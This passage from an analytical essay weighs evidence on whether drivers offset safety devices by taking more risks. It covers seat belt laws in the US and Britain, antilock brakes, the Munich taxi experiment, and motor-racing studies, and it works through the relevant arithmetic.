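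Maheshri and Winston (2026) make the most thorough case against the first two designs, in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They picture each driver as constantly choosing a speed, weighing progress along the road against the chance of a crash, while every other driver does the same. Drivers also choose a car, a route and a time of day before the trip. A driver's attitude to risk influences all of these choices, as well as whether they use a safety device.

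The argument holds even if drivers misjudge the odds, as long as feeling safer changes what they do.

The core of it is simple arithmetic. A person's chance of dying on the road is

chance of a crash × chance of death in a crash

Crash records contain information about the second term only. Suppose a device cuts the chance of death in a crash by 40%. If its users crash as often as before, their overall risk falls by 40%. If they crash 20% more often, their risk is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 of what it was, so the realised effect is 28% and f is −0.3. If they crash 67% more often, the benefit is gone. An analyst with only crash records would report 40% in all three cases.

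For example, GAO's own study in the mid-1970s compared drivers of older and newer cars in well over a million accidents in North Carolina and New York. Deaths and serious injuries were 15% to 25% lower in 1966–68 models than in earlier ones and at least 25% lower in 1969–70 models, with little further improvement after that. GAO estimated from these results that the standards had saved about 28,230 lives by 1974.

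To get from injuries per accident to lives saved, GAO had to assume that cars of every model year had accidents in proportion to their numbers on the road. If drivers of the newer, safer cars crashed more often, as Peltzman claimed, the assumption was false and the estimate too high. GAO called its figure an approximation and listed its assumptions, but its data could not have revealed this kind of compensation, so the estimate does not refute Peltzman.

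Researchers have tried several ways around the missing term. Some treat the drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes as a random sample of everyone on the road. Maheshri and Winston object that skilled, attentive drivers avoid many collisions that others would have caused, so the not-at-fault drivers in crash records are worse than average. Cameras inside cars record what happens between crashes, but people may drive differently when they know they are being recorded, and the riskiest drivers are unlikely to volunteer.

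Statistical corrections don't help much either. To separate a device's effect from that of its users' character, an analyst needs a factor that affects whether people use the device but is unrelated to their appetite for risk. Maheshri and Winston think such a factor almost never exists in this field.

They prefer panels, in which researchers follow many states over several years. When some states pass a safety law before others, researchers can compare the change in deaths in those states with the change in states that don't yet have the law. Because the death rate covers everyone who drove, including the many who never crashed, the result includes any compensation. They concede that such figures usually can't show which drivers benefited, or why. Another risk is that a state may start enforcing other traffic laws, or run a publicity campaign, at the same time.

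In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering used individual drivers' records to examine airbags and antilock brakes. Most earlier tests of compensation had found some offset but had relied on aggregate data, such as state and national totals. Twenty years later, Maheshri and Winston expect credible results at present only from aggregate data. They suggest that more detailed records will help, for example by covering every vehicle of a given model and trim level, including those that never crashed.

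### Comparing two people in the same car

Maheshri and Winston single out a method that Evans introduced in 1986, which compares two occupants of the same car to measure how well belts protect people. The method works very well for that purpose but can't be used for another.

Imagine a set of crashes in which the driver wore a belt and the front passenger did not, and suppose that 66 drivers died for every 100 passengers. In a second set, neither wore a belt, and 110 drivers died for every 100 passengers. The unbelted passengers act as a gauge of how violent the crashes were. Relative to them, the belt changed the driver's risk by a factor of 66/110, or 0.6, which is a 40% reduction. (These are invented figures. Evans's own estimate for belts was 42%.)

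Careful people tend to have milder crashes, and the method deals with this problem by comparing two occupants of the same car, who crashed at the same speed. But the comparison can't reveal risk compensation. If wearing a belt led the driver to go faster, the passenger crashed at the higher speed too. The data also include crashes that happened only because the driver felt safe, and these can't be told apart from crashes that would have happened anyway.

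Maheshri and Winston are therefore right that the comparison can't reveal compensation. Their other objection is less convincing. They say the comparison uses only cars whose occupants had different belt habits, an unusual group, and that belt wearers may die less often because they are safer drivers. But safer driving can't explain why one of two people in the same crash lived and the other died. If the comparison is biased, a better explanation is that the belted person was younger and sturdier, or that survivors falsely told the police they had worn a belt.

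They also go too far in dismissing all research that starts from crashes. They call the claim that such research is still useful for engineering "an empty vessel", and say that relying on crash tests for policy would "mistake the physics of the collision for the economics of the accident". But we need the physics to work out how much people compensate, because calculating f requires the engineering effect and a panel of states gives only the realised one. If a law cuts deaths by less than people hoped, the panel alone can't show whether drivers took more risks, ignored the law, or had a device that never worked well.

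Evans took his estimate of the protection that belts give in a crash, allowed for how many people had started wearing them and for selective recruitment, and calculated how far deaths should fall. He compared this with how far they did fall, and inferred that f was close to 0. His evidence about behaviour came from this comparison of predicted and actual deaths, which includes every driver on the road.

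Combining designs gives an imprecise value of f, because the estimates of the realised and engineering effects both contain errors. Even if the realised effect is exactly 30%, an engineering effect between 35% and 45% puts f anywhere from −0.14 to −0.33. That range is wide, but it is more useful than a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Motor racing

Crash counts for public roads are incomplete because minor crashes often go unreported. In motor racing, the organisers know how many cars started and how far they went, and every crash happens in front of spectators. Researchers can therefore count crashes and injuries separately and estimate both terms in the formula.

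In a 2007 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, though not by enough to cancel the whole benefit. In a 2011 study, Joel Potter found that Formula One drivers also drove more recklessly in safer cars.

The clearest case is a device that holds the driver's head and neck in place in a crash. According to Econlib, a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison found that after NASCAR drivers began to use these restraints, driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race went up.

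Both Peltzman and his critics could claim this as support, because the drivers took more risks but were still much safer. Both can be true because extra crashes multiply only the injuries that a device doesn't prevent. Suppose drivers crash 30% more often after getting a device that prevents 95% of injuries in a crash. Their injuries fall to 1.3 × 0.05, or 6.5% of the old level, and f is only about −0.02. With a device that prevents 20%, the same change in driving raises injuries to 1.3 × 0.8, or 104% of the old level. A mechanic in the pit lane has no such device, so in either case the extra crashes only add to the mechanic's risk.

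Racing is good evidence that people can respond to a device that only reduces injury, which Evans found little sign of on ordinary roads, but it is poor evidence of how strongly commuters respond. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 have died at 1,400 times the rate of ordinary American drivers, per mile travelled. At that rate, more than 30 million drivers would die in the United States each year. He doubts that the same process governs both groups, and their motives certainly differ. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win and has every reason to think about what would happen in a crash, while someone driving to work saves a minute at most and probably isn't thinking about crashing.

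## Lives saved by seat belts, predicted and actual

Seat belts offer the best evidence on how ordinary drivers respond to protection, because so many governments have made people wear them. In 1997 the US government set a target of raising belt use from 68% to 90%, which it estimated would save 5,536 lives a year. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) estimates 1,500 to 3,000, or 4% to 8% of all traffic deaths.

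Risk compensation could explain why seat belts saved fewer lives than predicted, but it isn't the only possible explanation. The people who start wearing belts may be careful drivers who seldom crash, and roadside counts may overstate how many people are wearing a belt when they crash.

### Working out the forecast

The official estimate relied on the finding that a belt prevents 45% of deaths among people who wear one. Suppose 1,000 car occupants would die in a year if nobody wore a belt. With 68% wearing them, belts save 306 and 694 die. With 90%, belts save 405 and 595 die. The increase from 68% to 90% saves another 99 people, which cuts deaths by 14%.

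In general, if E is the belt's effectiveness and belt use rises from u₁ to u₂, the proportion of deaths prevented is:

E × (u₂ − u₁) / (1 − E × u₁)

About 35,000 American car occupants died each year in the 1980s and 1990s. A 14% cut in those deaths would save about 5,000 lives a year, which is close to the official figure.

The 14% is an engineering effect, which assumes that nobody drives differently. Cohen and Einav estimate a 4% to 9% reduction in occupant deaths. If compensation explained the whole difference, f would be between −0.4 and −0.7, and drivers would be offsetting around half of the benefit.

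### State laws as an experiment

Cohen and Einav used yearly figures for every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York introduced the first state belt law in December 1984, and by the end of the period every state except New Hampshire had one. States adopted the laws gradually, so Cohen and Einav could compare states that had them with states that did not yet.

Comparing deaths with belt use gives the wrong answer, because people choose whether to wear a belt. They are more likely to wear one where the roads are dangerous, and a state with rising deaths may campaign for belt use. High belt use then goes together with many deaths even if belts save lives. Garbacz and Risa did not account for this in earlier studies. They found more deaths where belt use was higher and concluded that drivers were compensating. Cohen and Einav got the same result for both occupants and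 non-occupants when they compared states directly. When they allowed for lasting differences between states, higher belt use went with fewer deaths in both groups.

Conditions can still change within a state, so they used the laws as an instrument, meaning something that affects belt use but has no other connection with deaths. They predicted each state's belt use from its law, then related deaths to the predicted use. If people in one state start wearing belts because the roads have become more dangerous, the predicted use doesn't change, so this can't distort the result.

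Seat belt laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points under secondary enforcement, where police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. They raised it by about 22 points under primary enforcement, where police can stop a car just because the driver is unbelted.

Cohen and Einav's method would fail if states passed belt laws because deaths were rising. They found no link between the earlier trend in a state's deaths and the date of its law, which seems to have depended mostly on the legislature's other business. A publicity campaign that began at the same time as the law would also be a problem, and they admit there is no formal test for that.

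The range of 1,500 to about 3,000 lives saved comes entirely from their use of two different equations. In the linear one, each extra percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives, so 22 points save about 3,000. In the other, which is based on percentage changes, a 1% rise in belt use cuts occupant deaths by 0.13%, which gives the figure of 1,500.

Non-occupant deaths, which Peltzman also used to test for compensation, showed no statistically significant change. This is weaker evidence against compensation than it sounds, because only about 5,000 non-occupants died each year and the numbers vary a lot. The linear version's estimate implies that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would increase non-occupant deaths by about 5%. The percentage version's estimate implies a fall of about 1%, but doesn't rule out a 5% rise. If drivers did crash 5% more often, the 14% cut in occupant deaths would shrink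 to 10%, and f would be −0.3.

### Twenty-two more years of data

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. During the added years, 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a weaker effect, which was close to zero in one version of the analysis.

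They also dealt with a problem that economists had only recently understood. The usual method sometimes compares states that adopt a law with states that already have it. If the law's effect is still growing in the earlier states, this distorts the comparison. A newer estimator avoids the problem by comparing states that adopt a given law only with states that never had it.

With this estimator, primary laws cut occupant deaths by about 4% in their first year and 8% after four years or more. Risk homeostasis predicts that the benefit would fade over time instead.

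Non-occupant deaths did not rise in the main results, but they did in some alternative versions of the analysis. The table shows the versions with a rise, including two in which the rise could easily be due to chance. A significance level of 5% means chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about one time in 20.

| Version | Law | Non-occupant deaths | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
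| Logarithms, 1983–1997 (Cohen and Einav) | Primary from the start | +9% | 5% |
| Logarithms, 1983–1997 (Anderson and colleagues) | Primary from the start | +10% | 10% |
| Logarithms, 1983–2019 | Primary from the start | +8% | Not significant |
| Logarithms, newer estimator, 1983–2019 | Secondary | +5% | 10% |
| Weighted by population, 1983–1997 | Secondary upgraded to primary | +14% | 1% |
| Weighted by population, 1983–2019 | Secondary upgraded to primary | +3% | Not significant |
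| Weighted by population, newer estimator, 1983–2019 | Secondary upgraded to primary | +9% | 5% |

Anderson and colleagues describe the population-weighted results as consistent with compensation. Cohen and Einav could not explain their 9% result. It disappeared in the linear version but remained when they held belt use constant, which suggests that something other than belts was responsible.

Occupant deaths give another reason to doubt that new belt wearers were hitting pedestrians. By the formula above, a primary law that raises belt use from about 30% to 52% should cut occupant deaths by 11%. If drivers also crashed 9% more often, the cut would be less than 4%. In the same set of regressions, Cohen and Einav found a cut of 6%. The estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter, and ruling out compensation entirely would require explaining why nearly all the exceptions point toward it.

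### Who starts wearing a belt

The forecast also assumed that new wearers crash as often as everyone else. When only 14% of Michigan drivers wore belts, researchers photographed passing cars and used the licence plates to look up the drivers' records. In *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), Evans combines these records with data on fatal crashes to produce seven estimates of how many more crashes or traffic violations unbelted drivers had than belted ones. The estimates range from 28% to 86% more and average 53%. The difference was smaller in two-vehicle crashes, probably because careful drivers get hit by careless ones.

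*Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) reports that unbelted drivers on a freeway near Detroit tended to follow the car in front more closely than belted drivers did.

Evans imagines lining up all drivers from the most willing to wear a belt to the least willing, with crash risk rising along the line. As belt use goes up, each new group of wearers is more dangerous than the last. Compared with a world without belts, the proportion of deaths prevented is then

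E × u × (1 + k × u²) / (1 + k)

where u is belt use and k is 0.47, a value Evans derives from the 53% difference. The table compares this formula with the simple one, for a belt that prevents 45% of deaths.

| Rise in belt use | Fall in deaths, ignoring selective recruitment | Fall in deaths, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 16% to 45% | 14% | 11% |
| 30% to 52% | 11% | 9% |
| 40% to 90% | 27% | 29% |
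| 68% to 90% | 14% | 17% |

Selective recruitment helps explain why the early American laws disappointed people. The laws typically raised belt use from 16% to 45%, and the new wearers were mostly drivers who seldom crashed. But selective recruitment makes the shortfall at higher levels of belt use harder to explain. Once 68% of people wear belts, those who don't are the most dangerous drivers, so getting them to wear belts should save more lives than the simple formula predicts.

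Cohen and Einav's estimate could be low because they applied results from a lower range of belt use to a higher one. On average, the laws they studied raised belt use from 31% to 48%, but their estimate was for a rise from 68% to 90%. On Evans's curve, an extra percentage point in the higher range saves about 50% more lives than one in the lower range. Adjusting for this would raise their figure from 136 lives per point to about 210, and the total to about 4,600, most of the way to the official forecast.

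Cohen and Einav tested this possibility by adding terms to their equation that let the effect of belts grow as belt use rose, and they found no sign that it did. The curve would explain the gap if it were right, but their data don't show it. Evans measured the difference between belted and unbelted drivers when 14% of drivers wore belts, so the curve's shape at 80% or 90% is an assumption.

Roadside counts are another likely cause of the gap between forecast and actual savings. Observers usually count belts in daylight, but the risk of a fatal crash is highest at night. In American records from before the belt laws, drivers killed at night were only about 60% as likely to be wearing a belt as those killed during the day. If true belt use is 80% to 90% of what observers see, the simple forecast falls from 14% to between 10% and 12%. Cohen and Einav attribute their disagreement with the government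 to the official 45% being based on belt use among people in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use at the roadside.

Evans compared 14 estimates of how much belt laws had cut deaths with the curve's predictions. In 13 of them, the laws saved fewer lives than predicted. When Evans assumed that true belt use was 90% of the roadside figure, every prediction came within two percentage points of the estimate, so risk compensation was not needed to explain the gap. But at 80%, 12 of the 14 laws appear to have saved more lives than predicted, as if belts made people more careful. The sign of f depends on a night-time figure that nobody had measured properly, so Evans's range for f of −0.1 to 0.2 looks too narrow.

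### Watching people drive

Some researchers observed how people drove instead of counting deaths. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) compared drivers in Newfoundland, where a law raised belt use from 16% of drivers to 77%, with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. According to Evans, the researchers measured speed, following distance, the gaps drivers left when turning, and what they did when the light turned yellow. The only difference was that Newfoundland drivers became slightly more cautious, driving more slowly on four-lane expressways.

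This is strong evidence against a large response, because six in ten drivers had changed their habits and even a modest effect on each should have shifted the average. Lund and Zador also said that risk compensation had no merit as an explanation of deaths after belt laws, but their measurements can't support that claim. As Maheshri and Winston point out, a belt might make someone more willing to drive in a snowstorm, and a roadside observer would not detect the extra trip.

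Comparing the same person with and without a belt is a more sensitive test. In 1988, Streff and Geller had people drive a go-kart around an oval track for two sets of 15 laps. Some wore a belt throughout, some never did, and others switched between sets. The researchers reported that those who put a belt on for the second set sped up more than the other groups. This did not convince Evans because everyone got faster with practice and this group was the slowest on every lap, including the warm-up. He thinks the data show only that belts changed speed by no more than about 2% either way.

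Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, used real cars to investigate why deaths in the Netherlands had fallen less than expected after a belt law. People who didn't normally wear a belt drove along a motorway twice, once with a belt and once without. They then made a double lane change and braked in front of an obstacle. According to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, written by one of the go-kart researchers, the committed non-wearers in the Dutch experiment drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later when they wore a belt.

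The Dutch and Canadian results could both be right. After the Newfoundland law, 23% of drivers still weren't wearing belts, and they were probably the people most like Janssen's non-wearers. If committed non-wearers respond most to a belt, compensation would hardly show up in the early years of a law but would matter more as belt use approached 100%. But Janssen's drivers put on a belt because an experimenter asked them to, and they knew someone was recording how they drove. People may respond differently to a belt they have worn for years.

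A full offset is very unlikely in either case. Evans cites a calculation by Farber that new wearers would have to have 72% more crashes of a severe kind to cancel the benefit of a belt that prevents 42% of deaths. Insurance companies would have noticed even a much smaller increase.

### The British law of 1983

Britain made belts compulsory in front seats on 31 January 1983, and belt use rose from 40% to 90% almost at once. The argument about risk compensation had started earlier. A 1981 internal report for the Department of Transport, known as the Isles report after its author, found no clear sign that belt laws in European countries had reduced road deaths. John Adams, a geographer, argued that belts encouraged drivers to take risks and shifted the danger to pedestrians and cyclists.

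In the 11 months after Britain's seat belt law, deaths among drivers and front-seat passengers were 23% lower than in the same months before it. Adams argued that other changes could have caused the drop, and fitted British road deaths with an equation that included no effect from the law. Evans replied that almost nothing else changes annual deaths by 23%.

To settle the dispute, the government brought in two statisticians who had not worked with the department before, Andrew Harvey and James Durbin. Their results, as Evans reports them, gave both sides something to use:

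| | Deaths | Deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | −18% | −23% |
| Front-seat passengers | −25% | −30% |
| Rear-seat passengers | +27% | +3% |
| Pedestrians | +8% | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | +13% | +5% |

The rise in rear-seat deaths was highly significant, and the rises in pedestrian and cyclist deaths were borderline significant. None of the increases in the right-hand column was significant.

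Some of the rear-seat deaths probably occurred because people who disliked belts moved to the back, where the law didn't apply. Their move would also help explain why deaths fell more among front-seat passengers than among drivers. A 27% rise in severe crashes is not believable, because for driver deaths to fall by 18% despite that rise, belts would have to prevent about 55% of deaths, well above the usual estimates.

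The 8% rise for pedestrians is harder to dismiss. Evans's curve predicts that the law would cut front-seat deaths by 26%, but the actual cut was about 20%. If belted drivers crashed 8% more often, the 26% cut would shrink to almost exactly 20%, and f would be about −0.2. But the front-seat deaths fit equally well with no change in driving if true belt use was 90% of the roadside count, because the curve then predicts a 21% cut.

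The injury figures favour the second explanation. Far more pedestrians are seriously injured than killed, so the right-hand column is less affected by chance, and it shows no increase for pedestrians. If drivers had become more reckless, pedestrian injuries should have risen along with deaths. Harvey and Durbin cited this inconsistency as one reason for not blaming drivers, though they had no other explanation for the extra deaths. Broughton later found that total British road deaths, including those of pedestrians and cyclists, fell by about 6% with the law, so any danger the law moved onto other people was smaller than the benefit.

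### Do belts prevent 45% of deaths or 10%?

Maheshri and Winston think the benefit of seat belts is much smaller than most people believe. They compare estimates of 40% to 60% from crash tests and crash records with estimates of about 10% from state data, and attribute the difference to methods that ignore how drivers behave. They accept that the studies measure different things in different settings, but don't think the settings can explain such a wide gap.

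Most of the gap comes from measuring different things. The 40% to 60% figure is the effect of a belt on the person wearing it. The recent state figures, 4% to 6% and 5% to 9%, are the effect of passing a law on deaths among everyone in a car. Many of those people already wore a belt before the law, and many others still didn't afterwards. A primary law that raises belt use by 22 percentage points changes the behavior of about one person in five.

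For a belt that prevents 45% of deaths, Evans's curve predicts that such a law would cut occupant deaths by 9%, or by 7% to 8% if roadside counts are too high. Anderson and colleagues found 5% to 9%. We should therefore expect the law to reduce deaths by only a small percentage, even if belts are highly effective and nobody compensates. Maheshri and Winston's list also includes Peltzman's estimate of zero, which was for the effect of all the federal standards together, not of wearing a belt.

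They also note that American belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They concede that this comparison doesn't control for other influences, but say it is hard to identify any that could have hidden a large benefit. One obvious candidate is that Americans drove more miles in 2023 than in 2000. The death total also includes pedestrians, whom belts don't protect.

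Anderson and colleagues also used the state data to estimate the effect of belt use itself, which allows a fairer comparison. Their linear estimate implies that occupant deaths would fall by roughly 30% if everyone went from not wearing a belt to wearing one. This is three times the figure Maheshri and Winston give, but still below 45%. Compensation may explain some of the remaining difference. However, most of the people who responded to the laws were fairly careful drivers, and roadside counts probably overstated how many there were. Together, these errors could make a belt that prevents 45% of deaths appear to prevent about 30%.

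## Why antilock brakes saved fewer lives than expected

Antilock brakes have saved far fewer lives than engineers hoped. Some drivers probably did take more risks, and antilock brakes seem more likely than seat belts to cause this because they change how a car handles. But in two other good explanations, drivers kept braking and steering just as they had before. So the shortfall, which people often cite as proof that drivers offset any added safety by taking more risks, is weaker evidence than it looks.

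### Results from the test track

If a driver brakes hard enough to lock the front wheels, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers. If the rear wheels lock, the car can spin. Antilock brakes prevent both, as long as the driver keeps firm pressure on the pedal.

*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. No car slewed in 494 straight-line emergency stops with antilock brakes on. With them off, cars slewed in 72 of 88 stops on wet road sealant, 11 times by more than 45 degrees. Antilock brakes typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. They lengthened stops by 28% on gravel, because a locked wheel pushes up a heap of stones that helps slow the car. Drivers with antilock brakes on could also steer round a curve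 or change lanes on a wet surface while braking as hard as possible.

*A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) cites a 1986 estimate by Langwieder that antilock brakes on every German car would cut crashes involving injury or heavy damage by 10% to 15%. Langwieder based the estimate on the crash records of cars without antilock brakes, so it covered only the engineering effect and could not include any change in how people drove once they had the brakes.

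### The Munich taxis

A taxi company in Munich ran some cabs with antilock brakes and some without. Researchers used the fleet to test a prediction of Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that the brakes would not reduce crashes in the long run. They assigned drivers to the two kinds of cab at random, so careful drivers could not choose the cabs with antilock brakes.

According to Wilde, the company's taxis had 747 crashes in three years. The cabs with antilock brakes crashed slightly more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had somewhat fewer crashes in which their driver was at fault, and clearly more in which someone else was at fault.

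The researchers then hid accelerometers in ten cabs with antilock brakes and ten without, and recorded 3,276 hours of driving. Extremely hard braking was more common in the cabs with antilock brakes. Observers also posed as passengers on 113 trips along the same 18 km route, without knowing which brakes the cab had. Drivers with antilock brakes cornered more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, merged less smoothly and more often forced other road users to react suddenly. They also drove faster at one of the four points where the observers measured speed.

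The researchers listed six ways the drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. Wilde thinks the experiment supports his theory. He adds that crashes fell sharply in a fourth year, after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with very bad records. This fits his view that motives matter more than equipment, though drivers who have to pay for repairs also have a reason not to report minor collisions.

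The observers' ratings are the best evidence that antilock brakes can make people drive less carefully. The drivers had not chosen their brakes, and the observers could not favour either group. But taxi drivers have an unusually strong motive to save time, and the researchers recorded the driving in 1985 and 1986, a few years after the first crashes.

The crash result is less convincing. If each group had about half of the 747 crashes, chance alone could easily make one total 14% higher or lower than the other, so the study could have missed a real benefit of 10%. The German forecast also covered only severe crashes, while most of a taxi company's crashes are probably minor. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, thinks the brakes reduced total harm in Munich, because the crashes they seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented.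 Wilde says crash severity did not differ between the two groups. These claims conflict, and whether the offset was partial or full depends on which is right.

Antilock brakes could also have caused the extra crashes that were not the taxi driver's fault even if the drivers took no more risks, because a car that stops sooner is easier to run into from behind. Evans found signs of this in ordinary cars when he examined crashes in five American states. On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind.

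### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

By 1992, antilock brakes were standard on most General Motors cars. Congress had told NHTSA to consider requiring better brakes on all light vehicles, possibly including antilock systems. The agency began looking for a benefit from antilock brakes in its records of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993.

One study compared the last two model years of each car without antilock brakes with the first two that had them. It used fatal collisions with other vehicles on dry roads as a baseline, because antilock brakes hardly affect them. The cars without antilock brakes had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 baseline collisions, while the cars with them had 463 and 858. Relative to the baseline, fatal run-off-road crashes had risen by 28%. Antilock brakes had cut fatal collisions on wet roads by 24%, but the extra run-off-road crashes nearly cancelled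 this and the other benefits. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a 28% rise. In 1996, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration indefinitely postponed any requirement for antilock brakes.

Later studies found smaller increases that were no longer statistically significant. Many safety researchers took this to mean that the problem had gone away, although the studies covered only two or three years of crashes and could easily have missed a moderate increase. Kahane and Dang used 13 years of data (1995 to 2007) and found that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. The table gives their estimates of how antilock brakes changed the number of crashes. "Light trucks" includes pickups, SUVs and vans, and "slippery" means wet, snowy or icy.

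| Type of crash | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | +1% |
| All crashes, most of them non-fatal | −6% | −8% |
| Fatal, running off the road | +9% | +6% |
| Fatal, running off a slippery road | +34% | +10% |
| Fatal, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −14% |
| All at-fault collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads | −37% | −36% |

The changes in all fatal crashes and the two increases for light trucks could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. Antilock brakes prevent over a third of at-fault collisions on slippery roads. But leaving the road accounts for a much larger share of fatal crashes than of crashes in general, so they can prevent a lot of damage and injury while saving almost no lives.

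Figures that compare crashes on wet and dry roads are relative, which makes them hard to use as a test of compensation. In Evans's Texas data, 15.7% of crashes by cars with antilock brakes happened on wet roads, compared with 20.0% for the same models a year earlier without them. After correcting for the cars' ages, Evans estimates that the brakes cut the risk of crashing on wet roads by 18%, assuming they made no difference on dry ones. But the wet-road share would also have fallen if the brakes had made no difference on wet roads and drivers who had them had crashed more often on dry ones.

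Kahane and Dang's comparison has a related weakness. Their baseline is crashes that antilock brakes should not affect, including those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. If antilock brakes make such crashes more common on wet roads, as Evans found, the brakes look better than they are. The true increase in run-off-road crashes on slippery roads could then be above 34%.

### Riskier driving

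In a closed-course experiment by Smiley and Rochford, drivers who had antilock brakes and had practised braking hard with them drove faster on both wet and dry roads. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, point out that all the drivers with antilock brakes had first heard an explanation of the benefits. But in a national telephone survey, 65% of people who drove cars with antilock brakes had received no instruction about them, and 18% of all drivers didn't know whether their car had them.

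NHTSA researchers measured the speed of passing cars on ordinary roads in Ohio and used the number plates to find out which had antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study also compared different drivers, so it could not show that the brakes made people drive faster.

Mazzae and colleagues lent identical cars to 12 commuters for two months to compare how each drove with and without antilock brakes. The system worked for one month, and for the other the researchers removed its fuse and hid every sign of it. They described the brakes to each driver as a car salesman would, in a list of features, and said the study was about normal driving. The cars recorded speed, steering and acceleration 30 times a second.

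Brake type made no significant difference in any measure analysed. On the main stretch of road, average speed was 66.7 mph with antilock brakes and 66.8 mph without. Drivers followed the vehicle ahead at 1.5 seconds with antilock brakes and 1.4 seconds without, but the headway sensors worked for only half the drivers. The method could detect some differences between people, since drivers aged 18 to 25 spent 60% of their miles on that stretch at least 5 mph over the limit, compared with 22% for drivers aged 40 to 60.

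The result is evidence against a large response but not a small one. If crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, a 2% increase in speed, or about 1.5 mph on these roads, is enough to cause a 9% increase in run-off-road crashes. Twelve drivers may be too few to detect such a small change. Eight of them said their own cars had antilock brakes, so they might have needed more than a month without the system to lose any habits they had formed. The researchers also report that drivers did not brake harder with antilock brakes, but the pedal sensors were too unreliable for them to analyse the data.

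The antilock system came on only 17 times in the experiment. About half of those were because someone braked over a bump, and only one looked at all like an emergency. Antilock brakes appear to meet Hedlund's condition that people notice a measure, because the pedal pulses, but people can hardly get used to a pulse that they feel once or twice a month. A Munich taxi driver, who brakes in city traffic all day, must feel it much more often, which may be why the two studies disagree.

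In a 2006 study, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering looked for compensation by following individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, as some of them acquired cars with airbags and antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get both. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither device significantly reduced collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

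The study does not show that people drove faster, because it didn't measure anyone's speed and its conclusion rests only on the absence of a benefit. For antilock brakes, the best estimate from national records is a 6% drop in car crashes. Distinguishing a drop that small from chance takes about 2,000 crashes in each group, far more than a panel of individual drivers is likely to have. An airbag can't prevent a collision, so we would expect the number of collisions to stay the same if drivers had not responded to it at all.

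The pattern of American crashes doesn't rule out compensation either. A driver who trusts antilock brakes and goes faster in the rain gets some protection when the car ahead stops, but none when entering a bend too fast, because the brakes can't prevent a skid that isn't caused by braking. Riskier driving could therefore lead to fewer collisions and more cars running off the road. But it doesn't explain the timing well. Drivers need time to learn how much faster they can go, so the harm should have grown as they got used to the brakes, but it fell from 28% to 9%.

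### Misuse of the pedal

Many drivers had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which is the wrong thing to do with an antilock system. Others may have lifted their foot in alarm when the pedal shook. From 1995, NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers ran a campaign with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in run-off-road crashes shrank at about the same time. Improvements to the system can't fully explain this, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a significant increase for one set of cars in 1993 to 1995, but no significant increase for cars of the same model years in 1996 to 1998.

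The British survey by Broughton and Baughan also suggests that knowledge matters. They sent questionnaires to 80,000 car owners and received about 21,000 usable replies, which described 1,684 accidents. After allowing for mileage, age and other differences, drivers with antilock brakes had 3% fewer accidents overall, a difference that could be due to chance. Men up to 55 had 16% fewer, while women had 18% more and older men 10% more, but only the result for younger men was statistically significant. Among people who drove cars with antilock brakes, those who knew more about the system reported fewer accidents. They may have been more careful people, since someone who reads the owner's manual probably takes other precautions too. Even the best-informed older men had more accidents with antilock brakes than without.

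Misuse does not easily explain which crashes increased. If drivers were pumping the brake pedal or releasing it, they should also have hit more cars in front of them. But fatal collisions on wet roads fell by 24% even in the early years, when drivers knew least about antilock brakes.

One possible explanation is that only a minority of drivers used the brakes incorrectly. Harless and Hoffer, whose study Kahane and Dang summarise, found that drinking drivers accounted for almost all of the increase in run-off-road crashes between 1993 and 1995. With antilock brakes, drinking drivers were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected and sober drivers in 11% fewer. Harless and Hoffer suggest that drinking drivers took longer to learn how to use the brakes. But people who drive drunk are also the most likely to take more risks in a safer car, so the finding is also consistent with risk compensation.

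A simpler reason for the small benefit is that many drivers don't brake hard enough in an emergency to activate the antilock system, so it can't help them as it would a test driver who knows what to do. In one NHTSA test-track experiment, researchers suddenly moved a Styrofoam car into the path of drivers on a dry road, and 69% of the drivers did not press the pedal hard enough to lock the wheels or activate the system.

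### Steering during emergency braking

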